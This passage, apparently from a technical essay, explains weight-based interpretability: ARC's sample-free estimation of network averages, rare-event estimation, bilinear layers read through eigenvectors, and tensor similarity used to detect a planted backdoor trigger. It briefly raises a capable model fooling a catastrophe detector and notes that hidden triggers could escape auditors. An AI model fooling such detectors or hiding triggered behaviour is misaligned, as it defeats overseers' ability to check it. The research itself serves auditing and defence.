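3. It multiplies the covariance between units i and j by both of their expected gates, E[φ′(zᵢ)]E[φ′(zⱼ)].

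For example, suppose two ReLU units have pre-activations with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.2. Each is on half the time, so the covariance of their activations is about 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. The exact value is 0.053.

The higher-order versions also track cumulants above the second order, which are all zero for a Gaussian and so describe how a distribution departs from one. The third-order cumulants, for instance, measure skewness. In a wide network with random weights, these higher cumulants tend to be small because each pre-activation is a sum of many small contributions.

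With one hidden layer, the estimate of the average is exact. For deeper networks of width n, Wu and colleagues prove that their best method needs on the order of n/ε² operations to reach a mean squared error of ε², a factor of n fewer than sampling needs. The proof covers networks with independent random Gaussian weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. It applies as the width grows and the required error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n².

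For ReLU networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the method's error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. Results for GELU were similar.

### Errors that build up with depth

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods of this kind as alternating between exact steps and steps that simplify the result to keep it manageable. The simplifying steps introduce the errors. For example, suppose a second-layer unit in an extended absolute-value network computes ReLU(−|x|), so it is always off. If x follows N(0, 1), then −|x| has mean −0.80 and variance 0.36. A Gaussian with this mean and variance is positive 9% of the time, so replacing the true distribution with it gives the unit an expected gate of 0.09 instead of 0, even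 though the mean and variance are exact. This error then carries into the estimates for later layers.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error of their method grows at most like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and K is the highest order of cumulant it tracks. The relative error of sampling, by contrast, depends only on the number of samples. At width 256 with eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version of their method did worse than sampling.

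A public contest has since tested these methods on deeper networks. In its first phase, contestants estimated average activations in random ReLU networks with 32 layers of 256 units, and the best methods tended to be variants of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. A contestant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports that tracking only means and covariances gave about 40 times the error of plain sampling. Nearly all of this error was in the means. An error in the mean passes through each layer at roughly its original size, so the errors from all 32 layers accumulate.

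For the second phase, the organizers made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 units. This reduces L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, which lowers the conjectured error bound for a third-order method by a factor of 512. *Everything we tried*, by the contestant 504aldo, reports that analytic methods scored about 200 times better than sampling on these networks, under the contest's combined measure of error and computation. Without the third-order terms, using only means and covariances, the mean squared error was about 185 times larger.

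Averaging without samples can work very well in networks that are wide for their depth, but an accurate average doesn't yet explain the network in a readable way. A full table of third-order cumulants for 1,024 units has about a billion entries, and the final result is a list of average outputs, with no information about which inputs produce them.

### Trained networks

These results are all for networks with random weights, and the method relies on that randomness. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that particular higher-order cumulants can become much more important in a trained network. The method would then need a way to identify which ones to track. For example, if training makes a thousand units respond to the same feature, their contributions no longer behave like independent noise, and their sum can be far from Gaussian however wide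 the layer is.

Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. Instead of sampling inputs, they minimized their estimate of the average error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect that the estimates became less reliable as the network moved away from its random starting point. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that good estimates for trained networks are hard to get even for tiny models.

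ARC hopes to extend the method by updating "advice" at every training step, describing the structure that training has added. Wu and colleagues conjecture that some method of this kind can match any other way of estimating an average, as long as it has access to the training history. If so, we could, for example, estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. Even then, the method may not help an auditor who has only the final weights. Wu and colleagues think such methods will probably need information about how the weights came about, both for trained networks and for networks that someone has designed to mislead.

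### Rare inputs

The most serious objection to averaging is that it hides behaviour that occurs on few inputs. Suppose a network contains the unit

1,000 × ReLU(x − 5)

and x follows N(0, 1). At x = 6, the unit adds 1,000 to the output. But x exceeds 5 only about three times in ten million, so the unit adds just 0.0003 to the slope of the best linear fit. It also adds only about 0.02 to the variance of the output. If the rest of the output has a variance of 1, a polynomial could ignore this unit completely and still explain about 98% of the total variance, a share similar to the one that Belrose and Rigg report for their quadratic on MNIST. A high share of explained variance therefore can't rule out a hidden trigger.

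The expected gates contain more information than the average does. An auditor who lists them unit by unit would find a unit that is almost never on but has a very large outgoing weight, which is worth investigating. In the first layer, the unit's incoming weights also show which inputs turn it on. Listing the gates is less useful in later layers, where the tails of the distribution are less certain, or when the trigger depends on many ordinary units together.

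The probabilities of rare events can also be estimated directly. Wu and colleagues took random networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, and changed the last activation function to output 1 if a pre-activation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of exceeding 3. Using as much compute as 5,695 samples would take, their method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would usually not include a single instance of the event.

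*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the application that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) cares about most, which is estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then training the model until the estimate is acceptably low. To do that, someone has to define catastrophe as a function of the model's outputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* warns that a model smarter than the catastrophe detector could find ways to fool it.

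The measurements also provide little evidence about planted triggers. In a random network, an output usually becomes large because many small contributions happen to add up in the same direction, which cumulants describe well. A planted trigger is a structure that someone deliberately builds into the weights, and Wu and colleagues list adversarially chosen networks among their open problems.

### Whether a Gaussian is neutral

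A calculation from the weights and an assumed input distribution counts as a weight-only reading under the definition, because nobody runs the network on sampled inputs. One can still object that the distribution brings in information from outside the weights. The choice of distribution greatly changed the fit to the absolute-value network, where the same weights gave a slope of 0 under one assumption and 0.95 under the other.

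Belrose and Rigg reply that a Gaussian is the most neutral choice because it has the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of all distributions with a given mean and covariance. Using it therefore adds as few further assumptions about the inputs as possible. An approximant fitted to a Gaussian also can't overfit the peculiarities of a dataset. They see this as an advantage over sparse autoencoders, whose features may reflect the training data as much as the model.

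This is a good reason to prefer a Gaussian to a more elaborate invented distribution, but it doesn't make the choice neutral. The highest-entropy distribution depends on how we measure the inputs, so it changes if we describe an image by the logarithm of each pixel's brightness instead of the brightness itself. We also have to supply the mean and covariance. We can set them to 0 and I without any data, but then the average covers inputs that the network may never receive. In a language model, for example, a typical point from a Gaussian in the embedding space doesn't correspond to any token.

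Taking the mean and covariance from data gives a more relevant average. This requires only the images when the inputs are pixels, but for an MLP in the middle of a transformer it requires the activations that reach the MLP, which usually means running the model. Researchers who run the model don't need to assume a Gaussian distribution. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026), for example, records the inputs and outputs of a transformer's MLPs and fits a linear replacement to them by regression. The resulting matrix is the best linear fit to real activations, up to sampling error and a small correction for numerical stability, even if the activations are far from Gaussian.

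One advantage of an assumed distribution over sampled text is that an auditor can change it at will. If we move the mean of x from 0 to 5 in the earlier example, the rare unit's expected gate rises from three in ten million to one half, and the unit's effect dominates the average. We can do this without finding a text that produces such an input. When x is a single number, we can try every plausible mean, but when it has 768 dimensions, we would have to know in which direction to move the mean.

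## Layers without elementwise nonlinearities

If a layer is itself quadratic, its best quadratic fit is exact for every input, so an auditor doesn't have to choose where to average. Bilinear layers have this property. A bilinear layer is a gated linear unit without its activation function:

y = W₂((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

This approach changes the network instead of the method of reading it, so it only helps with networks trained with such layers or converted to use them.

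### A gate without a threshold

Let wₕ and vₕ be the rows of W and V that belong to hidden unit h, and cₕ the unit's outgoing weights. If we treat vₕ·x as the unit's gate, the effective map at x is

A(x) = (v₁·x)c₁w₁ᵀ + (v₂·x)c₂w₂ᵀ + …

This is the formula for a ReLU layer, except that the gates can take any value. A bilinear layer's effective map therefore also depends on the input. It changes with almost any change in x, whereas a ReLU layer's map is constant within each activation region.

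A bilinear layer applies a linear map that depends on its input x, but the map changes with x by a fixed linear rule. Doubling x doubles the map, and the map for the sum of two inputs is the sum of their maps. If x has 768 dimensions, the maps at 768 linearly independent inputs determine the map at every other input.

A map that depends on the input can still be easy to read. Thresholds are a bigger obstacle, because they let a unit do nothing in one part of the input space and a great deal in another. The unit 1,000 × ReLU(x − 5) outputs exactly zero for every x below 5, so you can't infer its behaviour above 5 from its outputs below 5. No polynomial can be zero throughout one region and nonzero elsewhere, because two polynomials that agree throughout any small patch of the input space agree everywhere.

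Ordinary data may still not reveal everything about a bilinear layer, because the data may not fill any such patch. If a corner pixel is black (zero) in every training image, a term that multiplies this pixel by another has no effect on the layer's output for any of those images. We can still calculate the term's coefficient from the weights.

Bilinear layers also avoid a problem with virtual weights. If features a and b are each either 0 or 1, the unit ReLU(a + b − 1) is active only when both are present, but its virtual weights suggest that each feature has an effect of its own. A bilinear unit can compute the same function by multiplying a and b. Its coefficients are 1 for the pair and 0 for each feature alone, which correctly shows that the unit responds only to the pair.

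### Interaction matrices

Multiplying out the formula for a bilinear layer gives output k as a weighted sum over all pairs of inputs:

yₖ = Σᵢⱼ bₖᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ, where bₖᵢⱼ = Σₕ cₖₕ wₕᵢ vₕⱼ

The numbers bₖᵢⱼ form a third-order tensor, which is a table with three indices instead of a matrix's two. They fully describe what the layer computes. A layer with 768 inputs, 768 outputs and 2,048 hidden units has about 227 million different coefficients, 48 times as many as it has weights, so the tensor is useful only if we can summarize it.

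Pearce and colleagues do this for one output direction at a time. Let u be a direction of interest, such as the one that raises the score of the digit 3. Adding up the coefficients with weights uₖ gives the interaction matrix Q, with entries Qᵢⱼ = Σₖ uₖbₖᵢⱼ, and the layer's output in direction u is xᵀQx. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, only the sum of Qᵢⱼ and Qⱼᵢ matters, so we can replace both with their average. This makes the matrix symmetric, and every symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ and perpendicular eigenvectors e of length 1. The output then becomes

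xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Each eigenvector is a pattern in the input. Its contribution depends only on how strongly the input matches that pattern, with no interactions between patterns.

Take a unit that computes a·b. It has w = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and an outgoing weight of 1. Before averaging, Q has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. Afterwards it has ½ in both off-diagonal corners, which gives two eigenvectors:

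| Eigenvalue | Eigenvector | Contribution | At a = 2, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +½ | (1, 1)/√2 | (a + b)²/4 | 6.25 |
| −½ | (1, −1)/√2 | −(a − b)²/4 | −0.25 |

The contributions add up to a·b, which is 6 in this case. Unlike the frozen maps for a·b, this description is correct for all values of a and b and doesn't require choosing which factor to hold fixed.

We can use the weights to bound the error from omitting eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. If the largest omitted eigenvalue has magnitude λ, the error for an input x is at most λ|x|². For example, with λ = 0.01, the error is at most 1 for any input of length 10. Few other methods in this field offer similar bounds, which Pearce and colleagues suggest could provide safety guarantees.

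A bilinear layer without biases produces the same output for x and −x. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained such layers to find the second-highest of four numbers. Reversing the signs turns the second-highest number into the third-highest, so the correct answers for x and −x always differ, and the layer can get at most one of them right. Accuracy levelled off at around 50% or below for distributions roughly symmetric about zero, but exceeded 90% for three others.

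Biases solve this problem. A bias acts like an extra input that is always 1, so multiplying an ordinary input by it gives a linear term. The interaction matrix gains one row and one column for these terms, and the rest of the analysis stays the same.

### Reading image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues tested the method on classifiers with one bilinear layer, trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. They calculated an interaction matrix for each class and displayed its eigenvectors as images. For the digit 5, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were large. The top two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors mostly respond to signs of another digit, such as an upward curve at the top right. In the clothing classifier, the eigenvectors mostly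 detect edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

A few eigenvectors account for almost all of the performance. In the earlier paper *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept 10 eigenvectors per digit in a model of width 300 and lost less than 1% in accuracy. The patterns are also fairly stable. When Pearce and colleagues trained models of the same size several times, the top eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs, so the patterns are unlikely to be accidents of one training run.

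The eigenvectors also revealed a weakness that ordinary test images would not. In models trained without added noise, some eigenvectors put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, which are almost always blank. Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to design a faint pattern that makes the model mistake other digits for a chosen one. The pattern uses only pixels that are active in less than 1% of images. They needed to run the model only to confirm that the pattern worked. An auditor would want to make this kind of prediction about unfamiliar inputs.

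Another test used an existing interpretability challenge, in which people have to work out the rule a network uses to label digit images "true" or "false". The label is "true" if an image resembles either a particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. Others had solved the challenge with a combination of methods and some knowledge of the data. Pearce and colleagues could not analyze the original network, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task. The new network had one large positive eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector was a recognizable image of the target picture.

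The result is impressive, but Pearce and colleagues knew the answer in advance, and the rule suits the method unusually well. An eigenvector's contribution is the square of its match with the input, so it is large for both a pattern and its negative, as the rule requires.

A single eigenvector can have more than one meaning. In the earlier paper, the positive part of one eigenvector for the digit 1 covered 1s with one slant, and the negative part covered 1s with another. Eigenvectors must also be perpendicular, while the features a network has learned may not be. Pearce and colleagues expect this to limit how interpretable the eigenvectors are when many eigenvalues are large.

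### Features in language models

In a classifier with one bilinear layer, the output classes supply meaningful directions u. The meaningful directions in the middle of a language model aren't known in advance, so Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of the MLPs to find them. If f and g are the directions of two input features, and Q is the interaction matrix for an output feature, then fᵀQg measures how strongly the two input features together drive the output feature.

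They applied this to a six-layer transformer with about 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. One output feature is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. Its strongest interactions are between features for negation and features that promote negative words. Neither kind has much effect alone. When "bad" seems likely to come next and the current word is "not", the layer shifts the prediction towards "good".

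This feature's interaction matrix has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. They resemble the two eigenvalues of a·b, as expected for a feature that requires two things at once. Using only the two corresponding eigenvectors, Pearce and colleagues predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 counting only text where the feature was active. They say they cherry-picked this example.

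The method was also tested more broadly, including on models with 162 million and 335 million parameters trained on web text. For most output features, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75. That figure covers only text where the feature is active. The correlation is generally lower when the feature is inactive, so the approximation is less reliable for predicting whether the feature turns on.

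The reading also depends heavily on the feature dictionary. Pearce and colleagues trained five sparse autoencoders on the 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the one before. The average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the reconstruction error barely improved (from 0.17 to 0.15). The MLP's weights were the same each time, so whether they looked simple depended on features learned from data.

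The language-model results therefore don't come from the weights alone. Once the features are given, the weights determine their interactions exactly, which is an improvement over Jacobians that hold at one input. But the dictionary may lack a feature for a rare trigger. It also brings back a threshold, because its output features are zero unless their total input is large enough. The method describes one layer at a time, since these models still have ordinary attention and normalization between their MLPs.

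### Stacks of bilinear layers

Each bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so L layers can multiply 2ᴸ inputs together. The tensor for the whole network has one index for each of these inputs and one for the output, so it soon becomes too large to write out.

Deep networks can be complicated even without thresholds. A bilinear layer with biases can compute 2x² − 1, and stacking ten copies gives a polynomial of degree 1,024 that crosses zero 1,024 times between −1 and 1. A ReLU network that folds a similar interval ten times is about as complicated. Both functions have short descriptions, but the polynomial's would be hard to find from a list of its 1,025 coefficients.

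Some questions stay hard even with two layers. Given whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ, a two-layer bilinear network can compute

(x₁² − 1)² + … + (xₙ² − 1)² + (a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ)²

This is zero only if every x is 1 or −1 and the last sum is zero, which means the numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete. So there is probably no fast method for deciding, for every two-layer bilinear network, whether some input brings the output down to a given value. An auditor looking for an input that triggers a dangerous output has a problem of this kind.

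One way to read a deep stack is to work backwards from the last layer to the input, using each layer's eigenvectors as output directions for the layer before it. Pearce and colleagues tried this on a two-layer digit classifier in their earlier paper and found interpretable patterns. But the number of eigenvectors multiplies with every layer. With a width of 300, two layers give up to 90,000 patterns per digit, and three give up to 27 million. Pearce and colleagues don't expect the method to be useful for realistic language models.

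Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, found a way to simplify a stack without writing out its tensor or following every branch. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Starting at the input, it rewrites each layer so that its outputs are perpendicular and of equal length, and moves whatever is left over into the next layer.
2. Starting at the output, it calculates which directions between each pair of layers matter most to the network as a whole.
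3. It removes the least important directions.

The number of operations grows in proportion to L·h⁴ for L layers of width h, so doubling the depth adds far fewer operations than doubling the width. Memory is the main limit for wide models because it grows with h³. At a width of 4,096, h³ is about 69 billion numbers.

Dooms and colleagues applied the algorithm to a three-layer network that reads house numbers in street photographs. It could remove about 70% of the directions between layers without losing accuracy. They also measured how many directions effectively matter at each of four points in the network. The count was 83 to 229 when they considered each layer's weights separately, but only 2 to 13 when they considered the whole network, because much of the complexity in a single layer had almost no effect on the output.

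The simplified network was quite readable. Its first directions included edge detectors and rough digit shapes, and the first two bilinear layers mostly added these up. About 90% of the size of these two layers' interaction matrices came from interactions with the constant input, which are linear, and only the last layer made much use of products.

The stack could have computed a polynomial of degree eight, but in practice it was close to a single quadratic layer, which probably explains why it was easy to read. Its depth also added little to its accuracy, which was 85.4% with three layers and 83.8% with one. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to be harder to interpret if they rely on complicated interactions across several layers.

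### Comparing two networks from their weights

Polynomial networks also make it possible to compare two networks without test inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that a good measure of similarity between networks should meet three criteria:

- It should not depend on a dataset, since a backdoor is active only on unusual inputs.
- It should ignore changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged.
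- Calculating it should remain practical for large networks.

Comparing outputs on test data fails the first criterion, and comparing the weights directly fails the second. For example, swapping w and v in the unit for a·b leaves the function unchanged, but the cosine similarity between the lists of input weights before and after the swap, (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), is zero.

Their measure, tensor similarity, is the cosine between the two networks' tensors after averaging over the order of the inputs. The two versions of a·b then have identical tensors, so their similarity is 1. In general, the similarity is 1 if and only if one network's output is always the same positive multiple of the other's. This follows because every polynomial has exactly one symmetric tensor, and the cosine between two vectors is 1 only when they point the same way.

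They also use a version that weights the entries differently, so that it equals the cosine similarity of the outputs averaged over inputs from N(0, I). For two bias-free quadratic functions with symmetric matrices Q and R, the average product of their outputs is

E[(xᵀQx)(xᵀRx)] = 2 tr(QR) + tr(Q) tr(R)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This version gives a² and b² a similarity of 1/3, because both are always positive, while the plain cosine gives 0.

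The measure needs no dataset, but it assumes a distribution of inputs. The choice of distribution affects how similar two different networks appear, but not whether two networks count as identical, as long as the distribution covers the whole input space. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared their measure with the similarity of actual outputs for nine distributions of four-number inputs. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of them and 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10. Many of the weights hardly mattered for those inputs but still contributed to the measure.

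#### A backdoor in a house-number classifier

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer bilinear network on images of house numbers, then trained it further to add a backdoor. They stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelled those images as 9s. Afterwards, the trigger worked 96% of the time, and accuracy on clean test images was 81%.

They compared versions of the network saved before and after the backdoor was added. Their score is the average similarity within each group minus the average similarity between the groups, so a higher score means a clearer change.

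| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine between weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on triggered images works best, but an auditor would need to know the trigger. Tensor similarity detected a change without that knowledge and pointed to the right class.

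However, the auditor would also need a clean earlier version of the network for comparison. A change in the output for 9 is not necessarily malicious, because the same measure changed similarly in another experiment when the researchers removed all 9s from the training data and later put them back. The backdoor experiment also doesn't recover the diamond. The eigenvectors of the interaction matrix for 9 might show it, but Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they tested detecting changes more thoroughly than tracing them to particular components.

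#### Ordinary networks and deep ones

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues claim that contemporary neural networks "do not appear to admit" a practical measure that meets all three criteria. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, this is too pessimistic. If two bias-free ReLU units have incoming weights w and v at an angle θ, the average product of their activations over N(0, I) has an exact formula:

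|w||v|(sin θ + (π − θ)cos θ) / 2π

Summing this over all pairs of units, weighted by their outgoing weights, gives the average product of the two networks' outputs. Normalizing that average gives a cosine similarity that needs no data, ignores the order and scaling of hidden units, and takes one short calculation per pair of units. The cosine is 1 only if the outputs are proportional. The backdoored network also had a single layer, so this kind of comparison did not require its particular architecture.

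The claim is much stronger for deeper networks. Stargalla and colleagues showed that deciding whether two ReLU networks compute the same function is coNP-complete once they have two hidden layers. A fast and exact measure that met the second criterion would solve this problem, so it almost certainly doesn't exist for all such networks. An approximate measure might still be good enough in practice.

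Tensor similarity can also fail to detect that two deep networks compute the same function. Averaging over every order of the inputs would require writing out the whole tensor, so for deep models Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues average within each layer separately. For example, one network might compute ab and cd in its first layer and multiply them in its second, while another computes ac and bd and multiplies those. Both output abcd for every input, but the layer-by-layer algorithm gives them a similarity of 0. For deep models, a similarity of 1 still guarantees that the outputs are proportional, but a low similarity doesn't show that the functions differ.

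To test the measure on language, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. It has no MLPs, and they replaced the usual attention pattern with the product of two linear ones, so the model is almost entirely polynomial. Across 101 versions saved during training, tensor similarity showed several distinct phases, while the other measures mainly separated the earliest versions from the rest. The researchers didn't identify which mechanisms changed between phases. Because the model has no MLPs, the experiment provides little evidence about the layers that cause the gating problem in ordinary transformers.

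### Performance, conversion and scale

Removing elementwise nonlinearities hurts a network's performance only slightly. In Shazeer's comparison, the bilinear layer's log-perplexity was about 0.03 lower than that of ReLU and GELU, and 0.012 higher than SwiGLU's. Pearce and colleagues trained small language models and found that SwiGLU needed 6% less training data to match the bilinear version. With equal training time, the difference almost disappeared, because bilinear layers are faster to compute.

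Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, replaced both the attention and the MLPs in 500-million-parameter language models with polynomial versions. The polynomial models needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Allowing for caveats, Riggs estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better. Dooms and colleagues' house-number classifiers were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth.

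For some tasks, multiplication is an advantage. In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compute a sum of two products that share one input. In the bilinear network, each active unit specialized in one of the products. Deleting units removed nearly all of the first product while keeping over 90% of the performance on the second. In the ReLU network, most units contributed to both products, so removing one product damaged the other.

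These tasks consist of products, so they favour layers that multiply. Nema and colleagues don't claim that the results extend to less structured problems. SwiGLU and GEGLU networks also had much of the same advantage in the paper's other experiments, so gated layers may already keep computations separate fairly well, even though their activation functions prevent an exact reading of the weights.

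Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, tried to improve performance by restoring an elementwise nonlinearity. With their settings, the activation function is approximately z/(1 + 0.5|z|), which is close to linear for small z and levels off towards 2 or −2 as |z| grows. In small story-writing models, this function gave a loss of 1.902, compared with 1.907 for bilinear layers and 1.904 for SwiGLU.

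They then calculated eigenvectors as if the layer were still bilinear. In digit and clothing classifiers, the most important ones were very similar to those of real bilinear layers. But the eigenvectors no longer reproduce the layer's output. At z = 10, the function returns about 1.7, where a bilinear layer would use 10. The error bound for omitted eigenvectors no longer applies either, and for large inputs the eigenvectors can give a very inaccurate description of the layer. The gain in performance is small compared with the loss of an exact description.

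The main reason for caution about bilinear layers is the lack of evidence from large models. In their August 2026 survey, *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues found only three substantive works that use tensors to interpret language models, and only one of them removes the elementwise nonlinearity. Pearce and colleagues analyzed single bilinear layers in language models with at most 335 million parameters.

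Developers who want a large bilinear model might not have to train one from scratch. Swish has a parameter β, and at β = 0 its gate is ½ for every input, which makes a SwiGLU layer bilinear. Pearce and colleagues started with TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters that uses SwiGLU. They gradually lowered β to zero over 120 million tokens of training, then trained the model on another 280 million at β = 0. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy with the same extra training but unchanged layers, and the gap was still shrinking. The conversion took 400 million tokens in total, about 0.01% of the 3 trillion used to train the original model.

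However, an auditor who reads the converted model is reading a different network from the original. The extra training keeps the two models similar on the training text, but it doesn't ensure that they behave alike on a trigger that never occurs there. The conversion could weaken or remove a hidden behaviour, in which case the auditor would find nothing wrong with the converted model while the original remained dangerous. Deploying the converted model avoids this problem, because the auditor has then read the network that people use.
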